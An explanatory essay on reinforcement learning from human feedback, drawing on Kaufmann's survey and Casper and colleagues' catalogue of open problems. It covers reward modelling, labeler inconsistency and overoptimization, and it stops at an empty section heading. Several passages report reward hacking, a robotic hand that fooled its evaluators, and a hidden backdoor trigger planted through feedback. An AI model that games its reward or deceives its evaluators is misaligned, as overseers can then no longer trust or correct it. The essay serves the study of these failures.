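# Timo Kaufmann on the limits and open problems of reinforcement learning from human feedback

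## How RLHF works and what the two papers set out to do

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system when nobody can write down exactly what the system should do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives numbers called rewards, and gradually learns to maximize the total reward. A programmer has to supply the rule that produces those numbers. This is easy for a video game with a score but much harder for a polite and accurate answer to a medical question, or for a robot handing someone a cup without startling them, even though most people can tell a good attempt from a bad one. RLHF replaces the programmer's rule with one that a second system learns from people's judgments.

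The idea has older roots in revealed preference theory, which economists use to infer what people want from what they choose. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) credits a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues with popularizing the method in its present form. That paper dealt with games and simulated robots. By 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were using RLHF to turn language models, which at first only predict text, into chatbots.

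Timo Kaufmann is a PhD student and research assistant at LMU Munich. His LMU profile, *Timo Kaufmann, M.Sc.*, describes work that combines reinforcement learning with preference learning, the study of how to infer what people want from the choices they make. On June 8, 2026, he began six months in London as a student researcher on Google DeepMind's Amplified Oversight team, which works on how people can reliably oversee increasingly capable models, according to LMU Munich's notice *Timo Kaufmann at Google DeepMind as a Student Researcher* (2026). Much of his own research concerns how much a person's answer reveals. A choice between two options shows which one a person prefers but not by how much, so in *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025) look for the strength of the preference in signs such as response times. He is best known as first author of a long survey of RLHF, written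 with Paul Weng, Viktor Bengs and Eyke Hüllermeier.

### From query to policy

The robot with the cup at first moves more or less at random, and the training program records what it does. The program then cuts two short clips from the recordings and shows them to a person. The pair of clips is called a query, and the person's answer, usually just "the left one is better", is called a label. Some interfaces also accept "equally good" or "I can't compare these". Researchers commonly treat "equally good" as a 50–50 split and drop the query if the person can't compare the clips.

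The labels train the reward model, usually a neural network, to score any piece of behavior in a way that fits the answers so far. Ordinary reinforcement learning then improves the policy, which is the robot's rule for choosing actions, using the reward model's scores instead of the programmer's. The improved policy behaves differently, which produces new clips to label, and the cycle repeats.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2025) gives several practical reasons for not having people assign rewards directly. People would have to score the system at least once per attempt, training would stall while it waited for them, and they would have to keep their scores consistent from one judgment to the next. A reward model removes the waiting, since people can answer queries at their own pace while the policy trains against the model's latest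 scores. The drawback is that the reward model changes during training, so the policy has to keep adjusting to new rewards.

In a chatbot, the policy is the language model, and each token (a word or part of one) is an action. Training starts from a model that has already learned to predict text. People compare pairs of its replies, and the reward model learns from these comparisons to score replies. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce replies with higher scores. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point.

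The two papers differ on the last step, repeating the process. Casper and colleagues describe RLHF as iterative in practice. Kaufmann and colleagues report that developers of language models generally do not go back and refine the reward model, which is why fixed datasets of comparisons are common in that field and rarer in robotics. This difference affects how far a result carries over. A reward model that gets fresh labels throughout training has a chance to learn about the policy's new behavior, while one that developers fit only once has to score that behavior using old labels.

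### From a label to a score

A label is a choice and a reward is a number, so the method needs an assumption that links the two. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. Write R(A) for the total reward of option A. The chance that a person prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))).

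Suppose A has a reward of 3 and B a reward of 2. The exponent is −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the predicted probability that the person picks A is 73%. The probability is 50% when the rewards are equal, 88% when A's is higher by 2, and 95% when it is higher by 3. Rewards of 103 and 102 would also give 73%, because only the difference enters the formula. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and a high score means that an option is better than the alternatives, but not necessarily that it is good.

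Fitting a reward model means finding the scores that make the human labels as probable as possible under the formula. Suppose the model scores A one point higher than B. If the person chooses A, the model gave that choice a probability of 0.73, and the standard penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability, is 0.31. If the person chooses B, the probability was 0.27 and the penalty is 1.31, so training pulls the two scores together. Over thousands of comparisons, these small corrections shape the whole scoring rule.

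For a clip of a robot, R(A) is the sum of the rewards at each step, often with later steps counting for slightly less. The person labels only the whole clip, not the moment that made it better, so training has to recover that moment from many comparisons, only some of which include it.

The formula allows for mistakes by letting a person sometimes pick the option with the lower reward. Many versions also multiply the reward difference by a rationality coefficient, a number for how reliably a person picks the better option. The formula still makes the strong assumption that a single scale of reward lies behind all the answers. If people tend to prefer A to B and B to C, the model must predict that they tend to prefer A to C, but real people can prefer C to A. Kaufmann and colleagues call this a decisive disadvantage, and they describe newer theoretical work that drops the single scale and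 looks for a policy whose outputs people prefer to those of any rival policy. Most of the field still uses a single scale, and so does most of their survey.

### What the survey covers

The survey continues a 2017 survey of preference-based reinforcement learning by Christian Wirth and colleagues. That field was narrower, because the feedback was a choice between two stretches of behavior and most of the methods learned a policy from those choices without a reward model. Kaufmann and colleagues focus on learning a reward model and cover more kinds of feedback. They list seven classes that can train a reward model on their own, including comparisons, direct criticism of a single attempt, corrections, and comments in ordinary language. In one technique, called reward sketching, a person watches a recording of a robot and draws a curve with the mouse to show how well it is doing from moment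 to moment.

They also consider only work in which human feedback defines the task, which excludes work where a reward function already exists and human advice merely helps the system learn faster. They focus on feedback that people give interactively, in response to what the system does as it learns. Applications within this scope include simulated control, robot handovers, Minecraft, image generation, recommender systems and language models.

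The survey has changed since it was first posted in 2023. An April 2024 version covered language models mostly under applications and datasets, while the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in July 2025 gives them a separate section. In the 2025 abstract, Kaufmann and colleagues also explain more exactly than before that the survey gives the fullest coverage to control and robotics, where many of the basic techniques began. This matters for readers interested in chatbots, because many of the methods come from settings where the reward model keeps learning alongside the policy. Many of the studies also test new algorithms on simulated feedback, in which a program that knows the true reward answers the queries instead of a person. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that this may be because collecting answers from real people is difficult.

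Kaufmann and colleagues say in the survey that it is debated whether RLHF can solve the alignment problem, which is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people actually want. They still consider it an important early step. The possible pitfalls they name include a system learning to manipulate the person teaching it or to exploit that person's errors of judgment. They sound more confident in the abstract, where they credit RLHF with a decisive role in directing the abilities of language models toward human objectives. I don't think the two statements conflict, because a method can do a great deal for systems whose work people can judge even if its effect on other systems remains an open question.

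### What Casper and colleagues set out to do

The other paper has a narrower purpose, which is to catalogue what is wrong with RLHF, mainly as developers apply it to language models. Stephen Casper of MIT and Xander Davies of Harvard led the group of 32 authors. They write that many of the flaws were familiar inside the companies, but that little public work had set them out systematically. In their announcement of the paper, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, they say they reviewed more than 250 papers.

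Casper and colleagues begin with the record of deployed chatbots. After RLHF, models still leaked private information, made things up, flattered users by agreeing with them, and could be jailbroken with prompts that got around their restrictions. Language models flatter users before RLHF too, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of this RLHF causes. The record is therefore good evidence that RLHF does not remove these faults, but weaker evidence that it produces them.

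The catalogue follows the training loop, with one group of problems for the human feedback, one for the reward model and one for the policy. A shorter discussion covers what happens when the reward model and the policy learn together. The catalogue also classes each problem as tractable or fundamental. Better methods could reasonably deal with a tractable problem within RLHF, while overcoming a fundamental one would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. Improvements to RLHF can ease a fundamental problem but not remove it, so developers should either avoid RLHF where the problem matters or compensate with other safety measures.

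Casper and colleagues class gaps in what people can see as tractable problems. In one of their examples, people judged a robotic hand from flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it looked as if it were reaching for the object, and the people giving feedback could not tell the difference. But Casper and colleagues consider it a fundamental problem that people can be misled. A reward model learns what people approve of, so a policy trained against it gains from anything that wins approval, including a confident tone in a wrong answer. Kaufmann and colleagues mention much the same pitfalls but judge them less severely.

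The authors add in a footnote that the distinction "is soft", and some of their placements are marginal. They class simple mistakes from lack of time or attention as tractable because developers can clearly reduce them, though nobody can eliminate them entirely, so "tractable" means something closer to "manageable" than to "solvable". They class the tradeoff between the cost and quality of feedback as fundamental, but any method that pays people for their judgment has a finite budget, so replacing RLHF with another such method would not remove the tradeoff. They acknowledge the general point when they note that many of RLHF's problems are broader problems of machine learning. The division works best as a rough guide to where more effort on RLHF is likely to help.

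### How the survey places the catalogue

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend the catalogue as further reading for people who have learned the subject from their survey. They describe it as a detailed account of open questions, particularly those about security, governance and transparency. In a table of related surveys, they mark it as covering reward models and feedback beyond simple comparisons, but not theory or label collection.

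The mark for theory is fair. The catalogue describes RLHF formally but does not review mathematical guarantees, such as bounds on how many labels a method needs to learn a policy close to the best one. The survey has a section on these guarantees.

Casper and colleagues devote a long section to obtaining human feedback. They discuss who the evaluators are. OpenAI reported that roughly half of its evaluators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and roughly half were aged 25 to 34, and it chose them partly for their agreement with its own researchers. Casper and colleagues also consider how a malicious evaluator could plant a hidden trigger by rewarding bad behavior whenever a certain phrase appears, though they note that nobody yet knows how feasible the attack is. They also cover careless answers, tasks too hard for people to judge, and the choice of examples to label. They warn that methods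 for picking informative examples depend on estimates of the model's confidence, which can be unreliable.

Kaufmann and colleagues evidently use "label collection" in a more technical sense, largely to mean active learning (choosing the queries whose answers will improve the reward model most) and the design of the interface through which people reply. The catalogue touches on the choice of queries but has no comparable review of methods. However, Kaufmann and colleagues also include the variability and reliability of people's answers under label collection, and the catalogue covers these extensively. The table's symbol for partial coverage would therefore have been the better choice.

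## Collecting labels from inconsistent and boundedly rational people

The Bradley-Terry formula allows for mistakes in people's answers but assumes that their underlying preferences are fixed. Kaufmann and colleagues question that assumption in the survey, citing the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, whose work indicates that people often construct a preference while answering a question about it, so their answers vary with the method of asking and over time. If so, a developer's choice between rankings and ratings partly determines which preferences the developer finds. Kaufmann and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Bansal and colleagues in which ratings and rankings of the same kind of material implied significantly different preferences.

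In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues searched PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, for cases where one person had rated the same reply more than once. One person rated a stock reply to "Hello" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues think the ratings of the greeting contain no information, because a greeting offers almost nothing to have a preference about. They think the neutral answer can seem balanced or evasive, and that its rating depends on which thought comes first.

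They put 25 of 44 such cases in the first group and 14 in the second. They had selected the 44 because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so these proportions apply only to inconsistent answers. Scores differed that much in about one in five of all the pairs of closely similar items rated by the same person. The ratings are also single scores, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete replies can be easier and produce steadier answers.

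### Systematic bias and random noise

Framing effects are changes in people's answers that come from wording alone. A labeler comparing two replies about an operation might prefer the one that mentions a 90% survival rate to the one that mentions a 10% death rate. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful requests are, Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls 100 and a reworded version 0. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent, 17% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. Some of these differences may come from misreading, since the reworded reactor request mentions maximizing power output and a hurried reader could mistake it for an engineering question.

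Order affects labels both within a query and between queries. Labelers tend to give too much weight to the beginning and end of a clip, so they may prefer a robot that fumbles the cup halfway through but finishes gracefully to one that is steady until a late wobble. Between queries, labelers improve as they learn the task, but their preferences may also shift.

Fatigue hinders learning because a labeler in the third hour of work may start clicking "left" every time, which survey researchers call straightlining. Too many options can have a similar effect. To get more comparisons from each reading of a prompt, Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had labelers rank four to nine replies at once. Ranking nine replies yields 36 pairwise comparisons, but a person keeping nine texts in mind may rank the middle ones almost arbitrarily.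 Kaufmann and colleagues connect this choice overload with bounded rationality, the way limited attention, time and information constrain people's judgments.

Anchoring occurs when something a person saw earlier influences their later judgments. If the example answer in the instructions is a bulleted list, labelers may favor lists afterward. Other people's answers and the system's own predictions can also act as anchors. Showing labelers the reward model's prediction encourages them to agree with it, and any errors they accept become new training data.

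Some of these effects add random noise to the labels, and others bias them in one direction. If each labeler independently picks the better reply 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven 92%, so extra labels reduce the noise. But if 70% of labelers prefer the worse reply because it sounds more confident, a majority of eleven picks the worse reply 92% of the time, and extra labels make the mistake more likely. Good design can sometimes turn bias into noise. If a labeler always clicks "left", for example, randomly assigning the replies to sides keeps those clicks from consistently favoring either one.

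Ghafouri and colleagues found signs of bias in PluriHarms. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and leaving out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The researchers conclude that inconsistency makes the result more lenient. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower scores may be arithmetic, because someone who rates nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The study leaves open whether the filtered labels would train a better reward model.

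### The rationality coefficient

The usual way to represent noise is to add the rationality coefficient, written β, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (R(A) − R(B)))).

When A's reward is higher by 1, the predicted chance that the person picks A is 62% with a β of 0.5 and 88% with a β of 2. The plain Bradley-Terry model sets β to 1 for everyone and predicts 73%. With a β of zero the person is guessing, and with a very high β the person almost never picks the worse option.

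The labels alone do not determine β, because only the product of β and the reward difference enters the formula. A β of 2 with a difference of 1 gives the same 88% probability as a β of 1 with a difference of 2. The same labels could therefore come from a careful person with a mild preference or a careless person with a strong one.

Separating the two requires calibration queries, for which the researcher already knows the rewards. If labelers know the scoring rule of a simple game and pick the clip that is better by one point 62% of the time, their β for that task is about 0.5. In 2023, Ghosal and colleagues estimated β from calibration queries and found that an accurate estimate improved reward learning. Kaufmann and colleagues object that most real tasks have no known reward to calibrate against. A β measured in a game may also not carry over to other tasks, since someone who counts points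 carefully can still be careless when judging politeness.

This often matters little for a single labeler, because doubling every reward doesn't change which option is best. It matters more when a developer combines feedback from different people or of different types. If two labelers want exactly the same thing, the developer can tell from their answers how reliable each is relative to the other. Someone who picks A 88% of the time has a β four times that of someone who picks it 62% of the time, whatever the scale of the reward. But if the labelers want different things, one who seems careless may actually disagree with the other.

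A somewhat unreliable labeler can be more informative than a perfect one. Suppose a robot can pour half a cup safely, or try for a full cup and spill everything half the time. If a full cup is worth 2 and a spill 0, the gamble is worth 1 on average, so the robot should play safe when half a cup is worth 1.5 and gamble when it is worth 0.5. A perfect labeler always prefers full to half and half to spilled in both cases, so the robot can't tell them apart from the labels. A labeler with a β of 1 picks full over half 62% of the time in the first case and 82% in the second. How often the labeler errs shows how far apart the options are in value, which their order alone does not.

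Errors reveal the strength of a preference only if they become rarer as the difference between the options grows. In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice, and errors of that sort carry no information about the strength of a preference. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers at Cambridge, Stanford and other universities had ten people compare pairs of chatbot replies to their own past questions, then repeat 75 of the comparisons three days later without seeing their first answers. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of cases, with 74% agreement where they had first called one reply "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better".

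The direction of the gap fits the theory, but the groups had 46 and 29 comparisons, so the gap could be due to chance. The researchers then tested their reward model only on the "much better" judgments because these were more consistent. This makes the test less noisy but leaves out the close comparisons.

### How often people agree

The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues collects figures from early language model papers on how often people agreed with each other. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the best of four texts, so random guesses would agree 25% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time. They agreed with their paid labelers 38% of the time on which story continuation was most positive and 46% of the time on which summary of a Reddit post was best.

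Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained their labelers closely, with a shared chat room, office hours and one-on-one video calls. When comparing pairs of summaries, where random guessing would give 50% agreement, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

Part of the rise from 46% to 77% came from the second task being easier to get right by guessing. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between guessing and perfect agreement people closed. Researchers closed 47% of that gap with each other in the first project and 46% in the second, so the task had apparently not become less subjective. Researchers and labelers closed 28% of it on summaries in the first project and 54% in the second. This suggests that the close supervision worked, although Stiennon and colleagues also left out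 comparisons in which someone had expressed indifference.

On the broader task of following instructions, Ouyang and colleagues report that their screened labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate, unscreened group agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening therefore did not visibly increase agreement, though it was partly meant to find people who were good at spotting harmful output.

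Such agreement rates make individuals look less reliable than they are. Two people with identical tastes who each pick the better reply 84% of the time, with independent mistakes, agree on only 73% of pairs. The rates also don't show how much disagreement comes from mistakes and how much from differences in taste. Stiennon and colleagues report that researchers reached about 95% agreement on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion may have exposed oversights, or one researcher may have deferred to another. The survey lists conflict avoidance among the biases that arise when labelers share their views.

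People still disagree when they have more time and expertise. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional work, experts compared documents from their own occupations and spent over an hour on each comparison. They agreed with each other 71% of the time.

Much higher agreement figures usually need closer checking. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for a dataset of over 40,000 comparisons, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They collected three to five answers per comparison, kept the three closest to each other, and dropped the comparison if even those were far apart, so the figure describes only the labels left after filtering. Filtering also does not always improve the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still better to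 include than to omit, and that excluding the labelers who agreed least brought no improvement.

### Why simulated labels mislead

Researchers avoid these difficulties when they test algorithms on simulated feedback. Kaufmann, Ball and three other LMU colleagues discuss this practice in a separate paper, *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, which they presented at a workshop in Turin in September 2023. They accept that simulated labels are cheap and make comparisons between algorithms fair, but they object that simulated labelers are always consistent and quick, so a method can do well in simulation and fail with people.

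Researchers often rank methods by how many labels each one needs. A method that needs half as many labels but asks questions that take people three times as long to answer uses 50% more of their time, yet it would look better in simulation. Simulation can also underrate human feedback. Christiano and colleagues found that systems trained on human answers sometimes did better than those trained on the true reward, probably because people gave credit for progress toward the goal.

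Besides fatigue and order effects, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues list a tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests, misunderstanding of the task, distraction, low motivation and differences in expertise. People also work at uneven speeds. In one of Christiano and colleagues' experiments, a labeler who departed from the usual schedule disrupted the training run. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues distinguish three kinds of disagreement: labelers' disagreement with their own earlier answers, with each other, and with the researchers.

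Most of the paper's practical advice comes from survey research. The authors recommend planning the order of the queries, since a run of bad examples can make the next one look good. Two of them had earlier seen signs of this when people labeled hate speech. Written guidelines generally improve the data, but the examples in them need to be chosen carefully because labelers anchor on them. The authors also suggest recording how long people take, letting them decline a comparison they cannot answer, and including test questions to catch careless work. Higher pay is less certain to help, because several studies found that bonuses did not improve quality. The authors note that many papers do not report who gave the feedback.

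Kaufmann and his coauthors acknowledge that researchers had measured little of this in RLHF itself. They knew of no study that had measured fatigue in reinforcement learning or tested whether distraction harms the feedback, and research on distraction in ordinary surveys had produced mixed results. Their list of possible problems is a good guide to what to check, but it doesn't show which ones are large.

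### One reward model or several

Kaufmann and colleagues describe two main options for handling labelers who want different things. Developers can learn a reward model for each person or, more commonly, one for the group's average preference. Suppose 60% of labelers always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones. A single reward model gives short answers a slightly higher score, and a policy that maximizes the score then writes short answers for everyone. The reward model's formula would also predict 60% if every labeler had the same slight preference for short answers, so the percentage alone doesn't show whether labelers firmly disagree or are all nearly indifferent.

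Separate reward models preserve disagreement between people. Bakker and colleagues used them in 2022 to look for statements that people with opposing views could accept. Myers and colleagues take an intermediate approach, learning a few reward functions that together describe a group. These approaches need more labels, and usually a record of who gave each one, because a mixture of reward functions cannot be recovered from pairwise choices without further context, according to a proof cited by Casper and colleagues. Ghafouri and colleagues add that a person's preferences must first be stable enough to be worth modeling separately.

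Developers also have to decide whose preferences the labels should reflect. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls one option extension, in which labelers stand in for the designers and extend their judgment to more cases. The paper puts Ouyang and colleagues' project in this category, since they wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. Under that aim, a labeler who disagrees with the researchers is making an error, but if the aim is to learn what the public wants, the disagreement is useful evidence.

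Casper and colleagues treat careless mistakes very differently from social disagreement. They class careless mistakes as a tractable problem, suggest better working conditions and quality checks, and note that paying per example encourages people to cut corners. These remedies are reasonable for inattention, but they address only part of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted it, so there is no obvious group to screen out. Constructed preferences fit better under another problem in Casper and colleagues' catalogue, the difficulty of representing even one person's values with a reward function, which they class as fundamental but marginal.

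They also call it a fundamental problem that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society. They argue that current methods treat differences between people as noise, so the majority's preferences prevail and under-represented groups may lose out. In an appendix, however, they describe this as a limitation of AI alignment in general rather than of RLHF. Giving up RLHF would therefore not remove the problem, just as it would not remove the tradeoff between cost and quality. Training several reward models still counts as RLHF, and it removes the technical limit of one reward function. But a system that must give everyone the same answer still has to weight those models, and no method of collecting labels can determine what the weights should be.

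## Fitting a reward model and optimizing against it

Good labels are not enough, because a developer still has to turn them into a reward. Reward misspecification occurs when the reward, or the assumed link from labels to reward, cannot express what people want. More labels do not fix this. If the assumed link is wrong, they only produce a more precise estimate of the wrong reward.

### When the model of human choice is wrong

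The Bradley-Terry formula needs some quantity that people compare, and most researchers use the return, the sum of the rewards in a clip. Suppose a robot loses one point for every second until it delivers a cup. In one clip it walks toward the person for three seconds, and in another it walks away for three seconds. Both clips have a return of −3, so the formula predicts a 50–50 split, although nearly everyone would choose the first. Knox and colleagues, whose work Kaufmann and colleagues discuss in their survey, suggest that people respond to regret, which is how far the behavior falls short of the best possible behavior. Walking toward the person has a regret of 0, while walking away has a regret of 6 because the robot has wasted three seconds and needs three more to get back.

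According to the survey, Knox and colleagues give three cases in which return-based labels cannot identify the reward and prove that regret-based labels can. Policies trained using regret-based labels also matched people's preferences better. But regret depends on the best policy, which nobody knows before training. The choice between return and regret matters mostly for robots and games, because researchers often treat a chatbot's whole reply as one action with one reward. In that case, comparing the regrets of two replies to the same prompt gives the same answer as comparing their rewards.

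Comparisons can also hide how much better one option is than another. In an example from Casper and colleagues, evaluators always value option A at 1. They value option B at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook its merits and value it at 0 in the other 60%. They therefore choose A most of the time, and a reward model fitted to their choices ranks A higher, even though B's average value is 4.

A single reward score cannot represent cyclic preferences. Suppose three labelers rank three replies A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each labeler is consistent, but the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three replies the same score, so the reward doesn't reflect these majorities. Under the newer theory that drops the single scale, the policy would pick each reply a third of the time, since no other policy would then win more than half of its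 comparisons against it.

Most RLHF research also assumes the reward hypothesis, the claim that any goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number. Kaufmann and colleagues report that researchers actively dispute it. One difficulty is fairness, which can depend on how a decision is made. If a robot has one cup and two thirsty people, many of us would want it to toss a coin. But the expected reward of a coin toss is the average of the rewards for its two outcomes, so it can't be higher than both. A designer could reward the toss itself, but only after realizing that the procedure matters. The survey cites recent work that keeps several totals, which could be one for each person, and combines them nonlinearly.

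Some errors in these assumptions do little harm. The survey reports a 2023 analysis by Skalse and Abate of three assumptions about how people act. The assumption that people always act perfectly tolerates no error, which makes sense because a learner that relies on it has to treat every mistake as deliberate. The Boltzmann model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to any number of options, tolerates a range of errors, and a third model, maximal causal entropy, falls in between. The proofs mainly concern learning from demonstrations. Kaufmann and colleagues see similar implications for RLHF, but a person choosing between two clips isn't demonstrating the task, so the proofs suggest but don't guarantee that learning from comparisons tolerates similar errors.

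A labeler may say which clip shows the task done better, or may answer as a teacher would, choosing whatever will help the system learn. Milli and Dragan found that a system always does worse when it mistakes a literal labeler for a teacher than when it mistakes a teacher for a literal labeler. A developer who isn't sure which kind of labeler they have should therefore take the answers literally.

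### Correct labels and a wrong reward

Even with the right formula and flawless labels, several reward functions can fit the same data. Some of the differences between them are harmless because they don't change the ranking of policies. Examples are doubling every reward and potential shaping, which adds a bonus when the system reaches a promising state and takes it back when the system leaves. The survey describes EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores such differences. It converts both functions to a standard form, rescales them and measures the remaining gap. A later version, DARD, counts only moves that are roughly possible in the real environment, because disagreement about impossible moves can make two reward functions look further apart than they are.

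Other ambiguities are harmful. Suppose that in every labeled pair the more informative reply is also the longer one. A reward for information and a reward for length fit these labels equally well, and they differ only on replies missing from the data, such as a long one full of padding. Casper and colleagues note that more than one reward can remain possible even with unlimited data.

Causal confusion occurs when a model learns something that merely accompanies approval instead of what causes it. Kaufmann and colleagues, citing Tien and colleagues, say current methods often make this mistake. In an example from Casper and colleagues, a starting model's correct answers also tend to sound confident, so the reward model learns to reward confidence. This can happen even when every label is right, which makes it a different problem from labelers preferring a confident wrong answer.

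Better queries can help, because comparing a short, informative reply with a long, padded one would separate the two explanations. But someone has to suspect the confusion first or have a method that finds such pairs. Another technique from the survey, feature traces, has people demonstrate behavior in which one relevant feature steadily increases. This works only if they can name the features that matter to them.

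### How overoptimization happens

A small error in the reward model can become a large one once a policy trains against it. Suppose the reward model slightly overrates padding. At first the policy can raise its score in ways that also improve its replies, such as answering the question. When those run out, padding is the easiest way to raise it further. The replies grow longer than any that people labeled, so their scores become guesses, and training favors whichever replies score highest. True quality falls while the score keeps rising, which is called overoptimization or reward hacking.

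Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They optimized against these models using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest score.

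Under both methods the judge's score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues describe the curve in terms of a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from their starting values. For best-of-n sampling they found

true score = d × (a − b × d).

Here a sets the initial gain and b the damage from optimizing too far. The true score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the last term is b × log d. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

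Ordinary random error can't explain the fall. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. A reply that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, 2 points better. Optimization would raise true quality half as much as the score, but would never lower it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those in the training data. In other experiments they had seen optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

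The judge in this experiment was also a model, so the results don't cover cases where the labels fail to match what people want. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters overoptimized about equally. But Casper and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues in which more capable agents were more likely to hack their rewards. Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes and warn that their curves may not hold for models that can actively manipulate a reward model.

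Newer work shows that reward models improve slowly with extra comparisons. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter judge, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest true gain that optimization reached with each reward model. This gain grew only about as fast as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the trend continues, improving by as much again as between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. A plain logarithm fits the smallest model's results almost as well and gives a figure of 150 million, which would also be very expensive to collect.

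The trend persisted when the researchers added noise that flipped a third of the labels. But they used the judge to find each peak, and a developer with real users has no such judge for deciding when to stop. They also selected or reweighted existing replies instead of training a policy.

Both the survey and the catalogue cite a finding by McKinney and colleagues that a reward model trained alongside one policy may fail to train a new one from scratch. The first policy's behavior determines what people label, so the reward model may be accurate only for that behavior. Even a reward model that has produced one good policy may therefore misjudge a new policy that behaves in ways the first never did.

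### What the remedies cost

Developers can collect new labels on the policy's current outputs. The survey reports that Abramson and colleagues, who trained agents in a simulated playroom, got better results from repeated updates than from a reward model trained only once. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting the same total distance into k rounds raises the true score by an amount proportional to log k, so each doubling of the number of rounds brings the same gain.

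Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF with simulated labels and small models. In the first round, the true score dropped below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at similar distances. Gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained. The most reliable approach was to train each reward model on all the labels so far and restart the policy from its original state. This requires paying for labels every round, training on a growing dataset and discarding the previous policy. When the researchers continued from the latest policy instead, it did not recover from overoptimization in the second round.

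Casper and colleagues point out that collecting labels too often wastes information in the old ones, while waiting too long lets the policy reach behavior that the reward model scores inaccurately. Fresh labels can even entrench a mistake, because behavior that the reward model underrates gradually disappears from the policy's output, and people can't correct scores for behavior they no longer see.

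Another remedy is an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores the developer combines by taking the average or the lowest. Taking the lowest is more cautious, because a reply then needs a good score from every model. Running several models takes more memory and computing time. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging added little over a single reward model at their smallest model size, but both averaging and taking the lowest score worked much better at a larger size. They combined models from successive rounds, so the result may not hold for models trained side by side. An ensemble helps only where its models' scores differ. If all of them learned from labels in which longer replies were always better, they may all overrate length.

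Developers can also limit how far the policy moves, usually by penalizing drift from the starting model. Casper and colleagues note that without this penalty, language models often end up producing nonsense. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, though, the penalty worked like early stopping. It ended optimization sooner but did not improve the true score at any given distance from the starting model. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings. A strong penalty also preserves the starting model's faults along with its strengths. Moskovitz and colleagues, whom the survey cites, also limit the reward, so that the policy gains nothing from raising a score above a certain threshold.

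The theory of Aouad and colleagues implies that the permitted KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would then justify only the same fixed increase, whether the developer started with a thousand or a million.

### Skipping the reward model

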